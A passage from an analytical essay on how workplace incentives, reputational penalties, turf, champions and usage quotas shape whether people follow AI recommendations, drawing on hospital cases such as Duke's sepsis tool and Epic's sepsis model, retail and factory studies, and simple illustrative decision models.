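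Many workers seem to take that risk, or at least do not volunteer the information. Holtz and Hobson (2026), in *The New Phase of AI Adoption is All About Behaviors*, cite a survey for Arden University in which 53% of workers did not tell their supervisors how they used AI. Some may never have had a reason to mention it. Almog's experiment shows reluctance more clearly, because about 30% of workers in the public groups, when asked whether their feedback should reveal their AI use, wanted the information removed.

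Whether people can hide that they followed an AI's advice depends on the tool. A hospital or warehouse system usually records whether staff accept its advice, so they can avoid looking dependent on it only by overriding it. With a private chatbot, a worker can follow the advice and present it as their own idea. A supervisor who approves that idea may think the worker has already judged it, when nobody has checked the AI's reasoning.

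### Will the penalty fade?

The penalty could disappear as AI use becomes normal. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people to imagine being new consultants whose report had disappointed a client. They felt more regret if they had consulted an AI tool than if they had asked a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller when others in the firm normally used AI. Company policy may also help. Dolan reports that in studies by Meyers and colleagues, the penalty was no longer statistically significant when the organization explicitly encouraged AI use. A smaller penalty may have remained, however, and Holtz and Hobson note that the penalty persisted when the organization had no policy.

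Experience with AI seems to reduce the penalty less. The hiring result from Reif and colleagues suggests that the penalty might shrink as more evaluators use AI themselves. But the managers in the Meyers studies penalized AI use even if they used AI, and so did Almog's returning workers. People may also apply a double standard. A manager could trust AI over their own judgment and still think less of a subordinate who does the same. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees.

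Some workplaces may already reward AI use. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them. Elsewhere, attitudes toward AI use have worsened. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many.

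Even a complete reversal would not make people follow AI advice only when they should. Almog shows why with a simple rule. Let *κ* be the probability that the AI is right, and *p* the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch when *p* is below *κ*. If evaluators also care about AI use, the worker will switch when *p* is below

*κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the penalty for AI use, measured in lost accuracy. The returning workers' ratings imply a *λ* of about 0.36. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, a worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer they were more than 49% sure of. If evaluators admired AI use, *λ* would be negative. At −0.10, the worker would give up even an answer they were 90% sure of, although the AI was less likely to be right. Admiration would replace one kind of error with another, and the new one would look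 like automation bias.

### What this means for high-stakes work

The evidence that following an AI hurts a person's reputation is fairly strong, but most of it comes from situations with little at stake. Almog's study is the best test of whether this concern changes what people do with AI advice, because the workers were doing a real job and hoping to be rehired. But they stood to gain only a $20 job, and mislabeling a picture of a bear would harm nobody. The clinicians rated an imaginary colleague, so their ratings show what physicians might fear, but not whether that fear would lead them to reject good advice about a patient.

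Almog argues that the experiment probably understates the problem in ordinary workplaces, where evaluators use vaguer criteria and appearing skilled can help with many future tasks. In Weitzner's model, the severity of the problem depends on the job. If a worker makes many similar decisions with clear results, the manager soon learns how skilled the worker is, and overriding the algorithm no longer does much for the worker's reputation. By this reasoning, the problem should be worse for rare, important decisions. Weitzner also assumes that the manager eventually learns which forecast was right, which is often impossible in medicine or criminal justice. For example, nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment the doctor rejected.

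Higher stakes could also have the opposite effect. A doctor who would ignore the AI on a routine scan to look confident may follow it when a mistake could kill someone. Evidence from courts does not yet settle the question. Almog cites research showing that judges change how they use algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increases, but the scrutiny increased as elections approached, which also changed what the judges stood to lose. A hospital could separate the effects of scrutiny and stakes by randomly choosing which radiologists' override rates their supervisors see and keeping the rest of the job the same.

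## When a recommendation moves authority from one group to another

People whose own reputations are safe may still reject advice because it comes from another department. A group's turf, meaning the decisions it regards as its own, may not match the organization chart. Two departments can claim the same decision, and a group can defend a decision it was never formally given. Advice can also intrude on turf without changing anyone's formal powers. For example, emergency doctors may keep the final say over every patient but still feel they have lost some control if software proposes what to do and another department can check whether they did it.

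Katherine Kellogg, Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu followed 15 AI decision support tools over five years around 2020 at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. In MIT Sloan Management Review, they traced users' resistance to three conflicts of interest. The benefits of a tool often go to another department, the extra work falls on the people who use it, and managers or other departments can see whether those people followed its advice.

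### The heart attack tool

The leaders of Duke's intensive care unit wanted to prevent overcrowding. Research had shown that patients with one type of heart attack did not need intensive care, so the leaders asked for an AI tool to help emergency doctors identify these patients and refer them elsewhere. A team that included cardiologists and data scientists spent a year building it. The tool added wording to each patient's record to explain why intensive care was unnecessary.

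The tool failed within three weeks of its launch. One emergency doctor said, "We don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job." The doctors had to enter data into a system outside their normal routine, and the tool mainly benefited the intensive care unit. Before the tool, managers could set a general protocol, but each doctor decided how to apply it to each patient. With the tool, senior managers and intensive care staff could see when a doctor had sent a patient to intensive care against its recommendation.

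The emergency doctors rejected the tool altogether, even though the people watching them wanted them to follow it. Visibility had a different effect in Almog's image-sorting experiment, where workers feared being seen following the AI.

Developers of other Duke tools found ways to soften each of the three conflicts:

| Conflict | In the heart attack tool | What developers did for another tool |
|---|---|---|
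| Another department benefits | Intensive care got relief from overcrowding, and emergency doctors got no direct benefit | For a tool that identified low-risk lung clots, they worked on making follow-up appointments easier for emergency doctors to arrange |
| The user does the work | Emergency doctors entered data into a separate system | For a kidney disease tool, a clinician in a new post checked the alerts before primary care doctors saw them |
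| Outsiders can see and influence the decision | Managers and intensive care staff could compare the advice with what the doctor did | For a sepsis tool, they left the diagnosis and the orders for tests and drugs to emergency doctors |

As with the heart attack tool, cardiologists asked for the lung clot tool, emergency doctors had to use it, and it recommended less intensive care for low-risk patients. This time the developers asked the emergency doctors early on what made their work difficult. They also persuaded hospital leaders to start measuring those doctors on how well they handled such patients.

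Some of these changes may have made the advice better as well as more welcome. Sending a patient home is safer if the patient has a follow-up appointment, so making appointments easier to get improves the recommendation. The new performance measure changed only what the doctors stood to gain.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article focuses on tools that succeeded and does not report how many of the 15 failed. It also does not report what happened to the heart attack patients, so it is unclear whether the doctors' refusal harmed them. Sendak and Balu worked at the Duke institute that developed such tools, and may have found the developers' view of the resistance more persuasive than the doctors'.

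### Choosing a tool that people will accept

Developers at a retail company met similar resistance from its fashion buyers, who choose the clothes the company will stock. When buyers choose badly, a retailer misses sales of clothes that customers wanted and has to cut the price of clothes they did not want. The developers built a tool to advise on these choices, but the buyers rejected it, so they built another tool to help store merchants decide when to mark down clothes that were not selling, and by how much.

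The second tool captured much less value, because it was used only after the company had bought the wrong clothes. The MIT Sloan Management Review article still presents the switch as good practice, arguing that a modest tool people use is worth more than an ambitious one everybody ignores. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the buying tool would earn $10 million a year if the buyers used it, but there is only a 10% chance that they will. The markdown tool would earn $3 million a year, with an 80% chance of use. The expected annual gain is $1 million from the buying tool and $2.4 million from the markdown tool.

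The switch is also a case of selection for palatability, because the buyers' opposition determined which recommendations the company would receive. The company could now get AI advice on every markdown, but not on the purchases that made the markdowns necessary. Since nobody had to reject any advice about buying, a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would make the company look receptive to AI.

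The developers' choice made sense because they took the 10% chance as given. The company's leaders could have tried to raise it, since they controlled how the buyers were judged. Managers at an online retailer saw the need for such a change when their recruiters neglected job applicants whom an AI tool had flagged. The company had judged recruiters by measures such as how many candidates with rare skills they found, and few applicants had those skills. But applicants were more likely to accept a job offer than people the recruiters had approached, so the managers realized they would have to reward accepted offers too. Switching to a less threatening tool can therefore make sense for a project team even when it is a poor policy for the whole company.

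A compromise may sometimes save the more valuable tool. In another example, fashion buyers wanted to keep the decisions they considered creative, such as how much red denim to order. The developers let them enter that amount, and the tool filled that order first. This arrangement preserves the buyers' authority and does little harm if they are good judges of fashion, but otherwise it also preserves mistakes that the tool could have corrected.

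### Nurses who had to persuade doctors

Authority is harder to negotiate when the person who brings a recommendation ranks below the person who must accept it. Duke's sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, put nurses in that position. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five patients admitted to Duke's main hospital developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died there. The hospital launched Sepsis Watch in November 2018, and the tool recalculated each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours, updating it every hour.

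Duke had already tried sending automatic alerts to frontline staff. For some high-risk patients, a pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff canceled 86% of the notifications. The designers of Sepsis Watch therefore sent its warnings to rapid response nurses, a specialist team that monitored the emergency patients remotely. A nurse read the patient's record and telephoned the emergency doctor in charge. The nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis, so a warning affected treatment only if the doctor agreed.

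The designers of the sepsis tool were careful from the start not to intrude on doctors' authority. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reported that the team tried not to appear to tell other people how to do their work. One physician said that many doctors feared losing their autonomy, and recommended calling the technology "predictive analytics" because "machine learning" had a bad reputation among them. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues), the team also avoided the phrase "code sepsis", because a specialized team helps manage patients with strokes and some heart attacks, whereas emergency staff were to keep every decision about diagnosing and treating sepsis.

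Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the tool's introduction for Data & Society, a research institute. They found that the nurses had to manage the difference in rank between themselves and the doctors, and did "emotional labor" to pass on the risk scores. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of their report, Royer (2020) says the arrangement reversed the usual hierarchy and caused some early tension. Emergency doctors did not consider sepsis a priority in their department and complained that the tool restricted their professional discretion.

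The nurses found ways to make the calls acceptable. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of them and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch began. Nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided telephoning just before a shift change. Some asked whether it was a good time to talk. One would say that the patient had come up as high-risk, mention details from the record to show it was not a "cold call", and then ask whether the doctor was thinking about sepsis.

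The nurses also deferred to doctors who disagreed. "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician," one nurse told Sandhu, adding that the doctors could see the patient and the nurses could not. Another thought emergency doctors would react badly to being told to start antibiotics, because they did not know the rapid response nurses or what those nurses did. Nurses sometimes waited for more information in the record before they felt confident enough to call, even though the tool predicted sepsis well within the first hour of a patient's arrival.

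The tool's frequent false alarms make this deference easier to defend. Only 20% of the patients it flagged as high-risk turned out to have sepsis, so a doctor who dismissed a high-risk warning would usually have been right. But a nurse who never argues also gives way when the patient does have sepsis.

Both groups told Sandhu that phone calls worked better than pop-ups, which doctors said they were more likely to ignore. Nobody measured whether polite calls led to more treatment than blunt ones, or whether doctors would have taken the same warnings more seriously from another doctor. Hospital managers reported that sepsis care had improved dramatically. But Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the tool's warnings or from the nurses' calls, which kept reminding doctors about sepsis.

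### Nurses who felt unable to refuse

A supervisor has also pressed a nurse to follow a sepsis alert against his own judgment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure as a possible sepsis case. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart noticed the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused.

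A doctor overheard the argument and changed the treatment. In Scientific American's account, the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care human nurses are pushing back* reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Either treatment would have avoided the rapid infusion that Hart feared. The hospital declined to discuss the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it.

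Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed a sepsis alert she believed was wrong. She thought it had not accounted for her patient's leukemia, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report. Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew blood, despite the infection risk and the added cost to the patient, and the test was negative.

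A test can be justified even if it comes back negative. If only one in five alerts is right, as at Duke's high-risk threshold, most tests will come back negative even when it is worth testing every flagged patient. UC Davis also disputed Beebe's account of the rules, saying that the protocol was a recommendation and that nurses did not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violated standards of care. But a nurse who expects punishment will treat the protocol as compulsory even if the written policy says otherwise.

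National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, could not override it at all. The figures rely on the nurses' own judgment of what was best for patients, and because the union is campaigning on the issue, nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

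The hospitals' alerts had different defaults. At Duke, nothing happened until a doctor agreed with the warning. In Henderson, the alert started a protocol, and the argument over it ended only when the doctor intervened. Beebe believed she was in the same position as Hart. In each case a doctor could reject the AI's advice much more easily than a nurse could. A doctor can therefore block a correct warning that a nurse brings, and a wrong instruction can go through because the nurse who would have stopped it lacks the rank to do so.

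Whether a recommendation is palatable depends on who can block it. A nurse who cannot refuse it may be in the best position to observe the patient, yet her objection may have no influence on the decision. Letting her override the recommendation would bring her knowledge into the review, but also her own interests, such as avoiding extra work.

### Workers who hid a better technique

People without the authority to reject a proposal can still influence it by controlling what their superiors know. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues found this at soccer-ball firms in Sialkot, Pakistan (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2015; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2017). They tested the effect of incentives with an experiment, though their study did not involve AI.

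The researchers invented a way to cut the balls' main raw material with less waste and gave it to a randomly chosen group of firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to gain, yet after 15 months few had adopted it. The researchers suspected that the cutters and printers were responsible. Firms typically paid these workers per piece, and the new technique slowed them down, at least at first. The workers gained nothing from saving material, so they resisted, in part by misinforming the owners about the technique's value.

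Suppose, with invented figures, that a cutter earns $10 a day, and the new technique reduces output by a tenth but saves $4 of material. The cutter loses $1, and the owner gains $4. The owner could pay the cutter an extra $2, and both would be better off. But the owner must first learn that the technique works, and the cutter is the person best placed to report that.

The researchers ran a second experiment among firms that already had the technique. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm a one-time payment of about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use it competently. The payment was small for the firm but significantly increased adoption. J-PAL, a research center that runs such experiments, adds in its summary *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* that worker and manager ability, firm size and product quality did not explain which firms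 adopted the technique.

This is stronger evidence than the hospital and retail cases provide, because the researchers changed only the workers' incentives, not the technique, and the workers became more willing to use it. The payment may also have worked by getting them to demonstrate the technique to the owner, who could then judge it directly. That would still mean that the workers' incentives had kept useful information from the owner. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, said in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics making soccer ball production more efficient* that getting truthful reports from workers may require giving them a share of the benefits.

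Managers can have similar reasons to mislead their superiors. Li, Zhu and Hua surveyed more than 100 top executives and conducted over two dozen interviews for a November 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Of the executives, 45% said returns on their AI investments had fallen short of expectations, and 10% said returns had exceeded them. The biggest barriers were organizational rather than technical.

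Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The People, Processes, and Politics of AI ROI* argues that AI upsets a hierarchy based on experience and headcount. Managers whose influence depends on the size of their teams may quietly block automation that would shrink them. In the warehouse company, for example, a regional manager with 12 buyers might have a bigger budget and more say in meetings than one with four. A recommendation to centralize ordering would threaten that influence even if the manager's own job were safe. The manager would also be the natural person to ask whether the region could operate with fewer buyers.

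The survey supports this argument only indirectly. Disappointing returns can have many causes, and top executives may prefer to blame the organization below them rather than their own choice of technology. The claim about headcount is the authors' explanation, and the survey does not show how often managers block AI for that reason.

### What the holders of a decision may know

People who resist losing authority may know things that a tool's sponsors do not. One emergency doctor told Sandhu that whenever they ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, a call came from Sepsis Watch an hour later about something they already suspected. Doctors also described false alarms, such as those for patients whose lung disease had flared up, and said that other patients went to intensive care without a warning from the tool. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients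 whom doctors had already cleared or begun treating.

Nurses at UC Davis made similar objections to the BioButton, a sensor that patients wore on the chest. The hospital introduced it in a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Managers said it could help detect bleeding strokes early, but Beebe pointed out that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke. It could not detect earlier signs, such as slurred speech. She felt managers treated nurses who asked questions as opponents of technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring, according to Scientific American.

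Many useful observations never reach an AI system. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has said that most models analyze medical records, which often leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. Kenrick Cato, a nursing scholar, makes the same point in Penn Today's *When AI overrules the nurses caring for you*. An organization that overrode every group defending its authority would lose these observations.

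But knowing more about the work does not make a group's objections reliable. The cutters in Sialkot knew more than the owners about how the new technique performed, and some used this to mislead the owners. Objections deserve more weight when they identify a fault that someone else can check. Hart could point to the catheter, and Beebe could list the signs of a stroke that the sensor did not measure. The doctor who said that emergency staff did not need a tool to tell them how to do their job gave the heart attack team nothing to check, but may have had better reasons.

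Compensating a group for what it would lose can also help show whether its objections come from knowledge or self-interest. Many of the cutters' objections were probably about their wages, since a payment was enough to increase adoption. Paying the nurses, however, would not have enabled the BioButton to detect slurred speech. If a group still objects once it has nothing to lose, it probably doubts that the recommendation is correct. If it stops objecting, that is weaker evidence of self-interest, because compensation can also persuade people to keep quiet about a real fault.

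## Champions, peers and orders from above

A recommendation that threatens one group's control can still succeed if someone outside that group champions it. In the warehouse company, the head of logistics champions the proposed central ordering desk and can raise it with the directors even if the analyst left it out of the weekly summary. The head of logistics can also vouch for the forecasts to directors who have no time to check them, and persuade the computing staff to send the sales figures automatically. Agreeing is safer for the other directors because the head of logistics would take the blame if shelves ran empty.

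Unlike a champion, a sponsor has formal power over money or people and can order a change. The operations director would be the desk's sponsor. An admired colleague, such as an experienced buyer whom the other buyers copy, can influence people without promoting anything. In health care, *Champions for improved adherence to guidelines in long-term care homes* (Hall, Flodgren and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between champions, who are usually the equals of the people they try to persuade, and "opinion leaders", who have higher standing.

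One person can fill several of these roles, and researchers often blur them. *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* (2024), a review of 23 studies, found 20 different terms for a champion. The champions promoted the technology, made it seem legitimate, trained their colleagues and helped them with problems. Only one study reported that champions received extra pay, and only one reported that they had time set aside for the work. Most of the others gave no information about either, so it is usually unclear what champions gain from the role.

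### Do champions increase adoption?

People who work on hospital technology projects often credit champions for the projects' success, but much of this evidence comes from individual cases. Shea and Belden (2016) reviewed 42 studies of health technology champions, 26 of which were case studies.

A 2022 review by Santos and colleagues covered 35 quantitative studies of champions in health care. Five of the seven studies of adoption by whole organizations found more adoption where there was a champion. Of 17 studies of individual professionals, only eight found a clear benefit. These studies were mostly observational, and the review could not establish that champions caused the differences. Most of the studies simply asked staff whether their project had a champion. People may be more likely to remember one if the project succeeded, and good projects may also attract champions.

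Randomized trials avoid these problems but rarely test a champion alone. Hall and colleagues found 12 trials in care homes, all at high risk of bias, and every one combined the champion with other measures, such as training or reminders. Only one small trial, with 69 staff, compared the same program with and without a champion. Adding the champion raised the rate at which staff correctly detected depression among residents by 23 percentage points, but the plausible range was 5 to 52 points.

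*Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* (Jolliffe, Lannin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 trials from a wider range of health care settings. Seven of the 13 trials that measured changes in staff practice found an improvement, as did three of the eight that measured results for patients. These trials also combined champions with other interventions, so neither the successes nor the failures show how much difference the champions made.

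The trials in both reviews promoted practices that already had evidence behind them, so they cannot show whether champions help correct proposals more than wrong ones. A persuasive champion might raise adoption of both equally.

### When a champion's backing is evidence

A director who cannot judge the forecasting system may treat the head of logistics's enthusiasm as a sign that the central desk would work. How good a sign it is depends on what the champion knows and stands to gain. Suppose that, once the company adopts a proposal, its champion gains *G* in reputation if it turns out to be correct and loses *L* if it turns out to be wrong. The champion also gains *A* from adoption itself, such as a larger team or praise for being innovative. A champion who puts the probability that the proposal is correct at *p* benefits on average from getting it adopted if

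*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* + *A* > 0

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than (*L* − *A*)/(*G* + *L*).

A champion might gain 1 if a proposal is correct and lose 3 if it is wrong. If adoption itself brings no gain, the champion should promote only proposals that seem more than 75% likely to be correct. If adoption brings a gain of 2, the threshold falls to 25%. If it brings more than 3, the champion benefits from promoting anything, so the director learns nothing from their support, though their refusal to support a proposal would be a serious warning.

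The champion also has to bear the loss from being wrong. In Keen's Reputation game, the manager leaves before the new system collapses, so *L* is close to zero and even a small chance of success is reason enough to promote the system.

A champion who would suffer for a mistake can still be badly informed. If the head of logistics has seen only the vendor's demonstration, their 75% confidence may be sincere but weak evidence. Their support is strong evidence only if they know enough to tell good proposals from bad ones and would suffer for being wrong. A champion who lacks that knowledge or personal stake can make up for it with evidence that others can check, such as the results of a trial in one region.

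### Following colleagues

Colleagues who use a tool seem to be more reliable sources on it than its champion, since most of them gain nothing from its adoption. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had begun using AI to sort chest X-rays. If the tool marked an X-ray as normal, the doctor could act on that result without waiting for a radiologist's report. A radiologist still checked every image, usually by the next day.

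One doctor described a "herd effect" and said they would probably be less willing to use the tool if many colleagues avoided it. Another said the team's approval would make it more credible. Following colleagues is reasonable if they have judged the tool independently. Suppose a tool is as likely to be good as bad, and any doctor who tests it has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If three doctors test it independently and all approve, the probability that it is good is about 93%. If one doctor tests it and approves, and the other two copy that doctor, the probability is only 70%, but a newcomer would still see three satisfied colleagues.

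The Singapore doctors could form their own opinions of the tool by comparing its results with the radiologists' reports, but this would take time. One doctor saw perhaps two chest X-rays a day. The tool marked about 30% of the clinic's X-rays as normal, and in an earlier local test about 9% of its "normal" results were wrong. At those rates, the doctor would see about 12 "normal" results in a month of 20 working days. Only about one of them would be wrong, so a month without an error would be weak evidence that the tool was accurate.

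The doctors also treated their institution's support as evidence. One said the tool seemed more credible "when the whole institution has put weight behind it", and many assumed that somebody had tested it thoroughly. They were right in this case, because the team behind the program had tested the tool on local X-rays and adjusted it to catch 93.2% of the abnormal ones, although it would also flag 28% of the normal ones. But the doctors might have trusted an untested tool just as much. One doctor said that staff in their workplace follow their superiors' orders without asking why.

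Another doctor warned that wide use "doesn't necessarily mean that it's correct" and said she was the one who would have to call a patient back after a mistake. That responsibility gave her a reason to check the tool, one that a distant sponsor might lack. The interviews show what doctors at one clinic believed had influenced them during the first months, but not how strongly. The doctors may also have held back criticism, because a doctor conducted the interviews at their workplace and a colleague who oversaw the program attended two of them.

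### Quotas and faked adoption

Senior managers can require people to use AI instead of persuading them. In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that some employers set quotas for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, or for time logged on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the report, in which Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University says, "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value."

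*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of a quota for AI use at a large medical-device company in China. The company gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. After a month, only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined people who repeatedly fell short. Three months later, after complaints about the time this took, headquarters cut the target to 100.

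| | Target of 200 queries | Target of 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or unrelated to work | 31% | 18% |

The original quota did get people to try the assistant. By the end of June, just before the target changed, 59.1% had used it at least once. But many employees rushed to reach 200 at the end of the month, and nearly a third of the queries were repetitions or unrelated to work.

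Branches switched to the lower target at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The lower target cut the average employee's monthly total by about 29 queries, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The small fall in other queries could have been due to chance. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%. However, the sales data came from only eight branches and do not show whether people saved time or used the assistant better. A manager who watched only query counts would have seen a 30% drop and might have thought adoption was failing.

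Some employees agree to use AI and then avoid it. *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (Dunham, 2026) describes research by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School, who call this "symbolic adoption". Narayandas summed up the attitude as "I will smile, but I will not adopt." The researchers think people do this when AI threatens their sense of being capable, for example by taking over the part of the job that required expertise.

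Quotas can also lead people to exaggerate how much they use AI. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article about AI use in performance reviews from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that some employees had to pass off plans they had written by hand as AI-made to get them approved. Elsewhere, managers may trust people less for using AI. In both cases, the AI label affects judgment even when the work is the same.

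A less coercive approach may produce more genuine use. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a study by Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim, who observed two similar divisions of a law firm for nearly two years. One manager presented an AI drafting tool as a way to work faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather do, and gave them training and time to explore the tool. The second group used the tool 58% more than the first. The extra training and time may explain much of the difference, and greater use does not mean the tool's advice was right.

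### How weak advice gets through

Employees can meet a token quota by asking the AI pointless questions and ignoring the answers, which wastes time but doesn't change their decisions. Quotas for how much AI output people accept are riskier. Huxiu reports that an internet company in Shenzhen required AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and that missing the target affected their quarterly reviews. A programmer at 78% near the end of a quarter has a reason to accept code they would otherwise reject.

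Suppose the organization now demands 800 acceptances from the impartial reviewer in the earlier example, who accepted 350 correct and 90 wrong recommendations out of 1,000. The reviewer fills the quota by picking 360 of the rejected recommendations at random. On average, 225 of these would be correct and 135 wrong. This would raise the total of wrong recommendations implemented from 90 to 225, and the share of accepted advice that is correct would fall from 79.5% to 71.9%. The organization would also gain 225 correct recommendations, so the quota would do more harm than good only if the harm from a wrong recommendation were more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a correct one.

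Fear of replacement can weaken review further. One employee told Huxiu that they left the AI's mistakes uncorrected because they feared losing their job if it learned to do the work properly. Managers who saw that a person had approved the output would assume that the person had fixed any errors.

Some employers are reconsidering their push for staff to use AI more. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) links the change to the rising cost of the tools. Cost may give managers a reason to cut wasteful use, but they cannot tell from it which advice was wrong.

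### The Epic sepsis model

A tool can spread widely even if its accuracy is poor in many of the places that use it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it "perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care" in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

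Researchers often judge such a model by the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing scores 50%. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 47% to 83%. The weak results may be due to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicions.

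In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. For the second row of the table, they set each model to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
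|---|---|---|
| Probability of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, although at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1, compared with 95 that used version 2.

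Hospitals may have installed and kept version 1 of the sepsis model for reasons other than politics. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, which encouraged hospitals to install automated tools. Switching to version 2 takes work because staff have to match it to local records and train it. Version 1 also performed fairly well at some sites, so some hospitals may have had good reason to keep it. Even where a model is installed, doctors may not follow its alerts.

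The model's popularity was still a poor guide to how well it would work in a particular hospital, and its maker's figures probably were too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models generally performed worse in outside tests than Epic had reported. Copying another hospital's settings would not have been safe either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, the University of Michigan had to flag patients who scored at least 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37.

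Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, tested version 2 on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians could not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 hospital visits. At a setting that caught 82% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each one with sepsis.

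## Blame, liability and the pull of existing practice

People tend to blame a decision-maker less for a bad result that follows normal practice than for the same result after an unusual choice. A hospital whose sepsis model missed a patient could defend its choice more easily if the model was Epic's, which hundreds of other hospitals had chosen, than if it was an obscure one. Advice to do something unusual is therefore less appealing, even if it threatens nobody's budget or authority. Preti connects this to norm theory, the idea in psychology that people feel more comfortable with actions they can justify by an accepted rule.

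### The price of an unusual choice

Suppose a doctor can continue a patient's usual treatment or switch to an alternative that an AI system recommends. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the doctor counts harm to the patient as a loss of 10 points and expects to lose a further 2 points in blame if the usual treatment fails, or 10 if the alternative fails.

| Treatment | Harm to the patient | Blame | Total loss if it fails | Chance that it fails | Average loss |
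|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| AI's alternative | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15% | 3.0 |

The alternative would prevent a bad result for five in every hundred patients, but the doctor loses less on average by refusing it. A doctor who considered only the patients would switch, because doing so would reduce the loss from 2.0 to 1.5.

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the usual treatment fails and *r* the chance that the alternative fails. If *H* is the harm, *b* the blame for a usual failure and *B* the blame for an unusual one, the doctor switches only if

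*r*/*q* < (*H* + *b*)/(*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side here is 12/20, or 0.6, so the alternative must fail in fewer than 12% of cases for the doctor to accept it. If the AI recommends the usual treatment instead, accepting it adds no blame. The doctor therefore does best to accept advice that matches what they would have done anyway and hold other advice to a higher standard.

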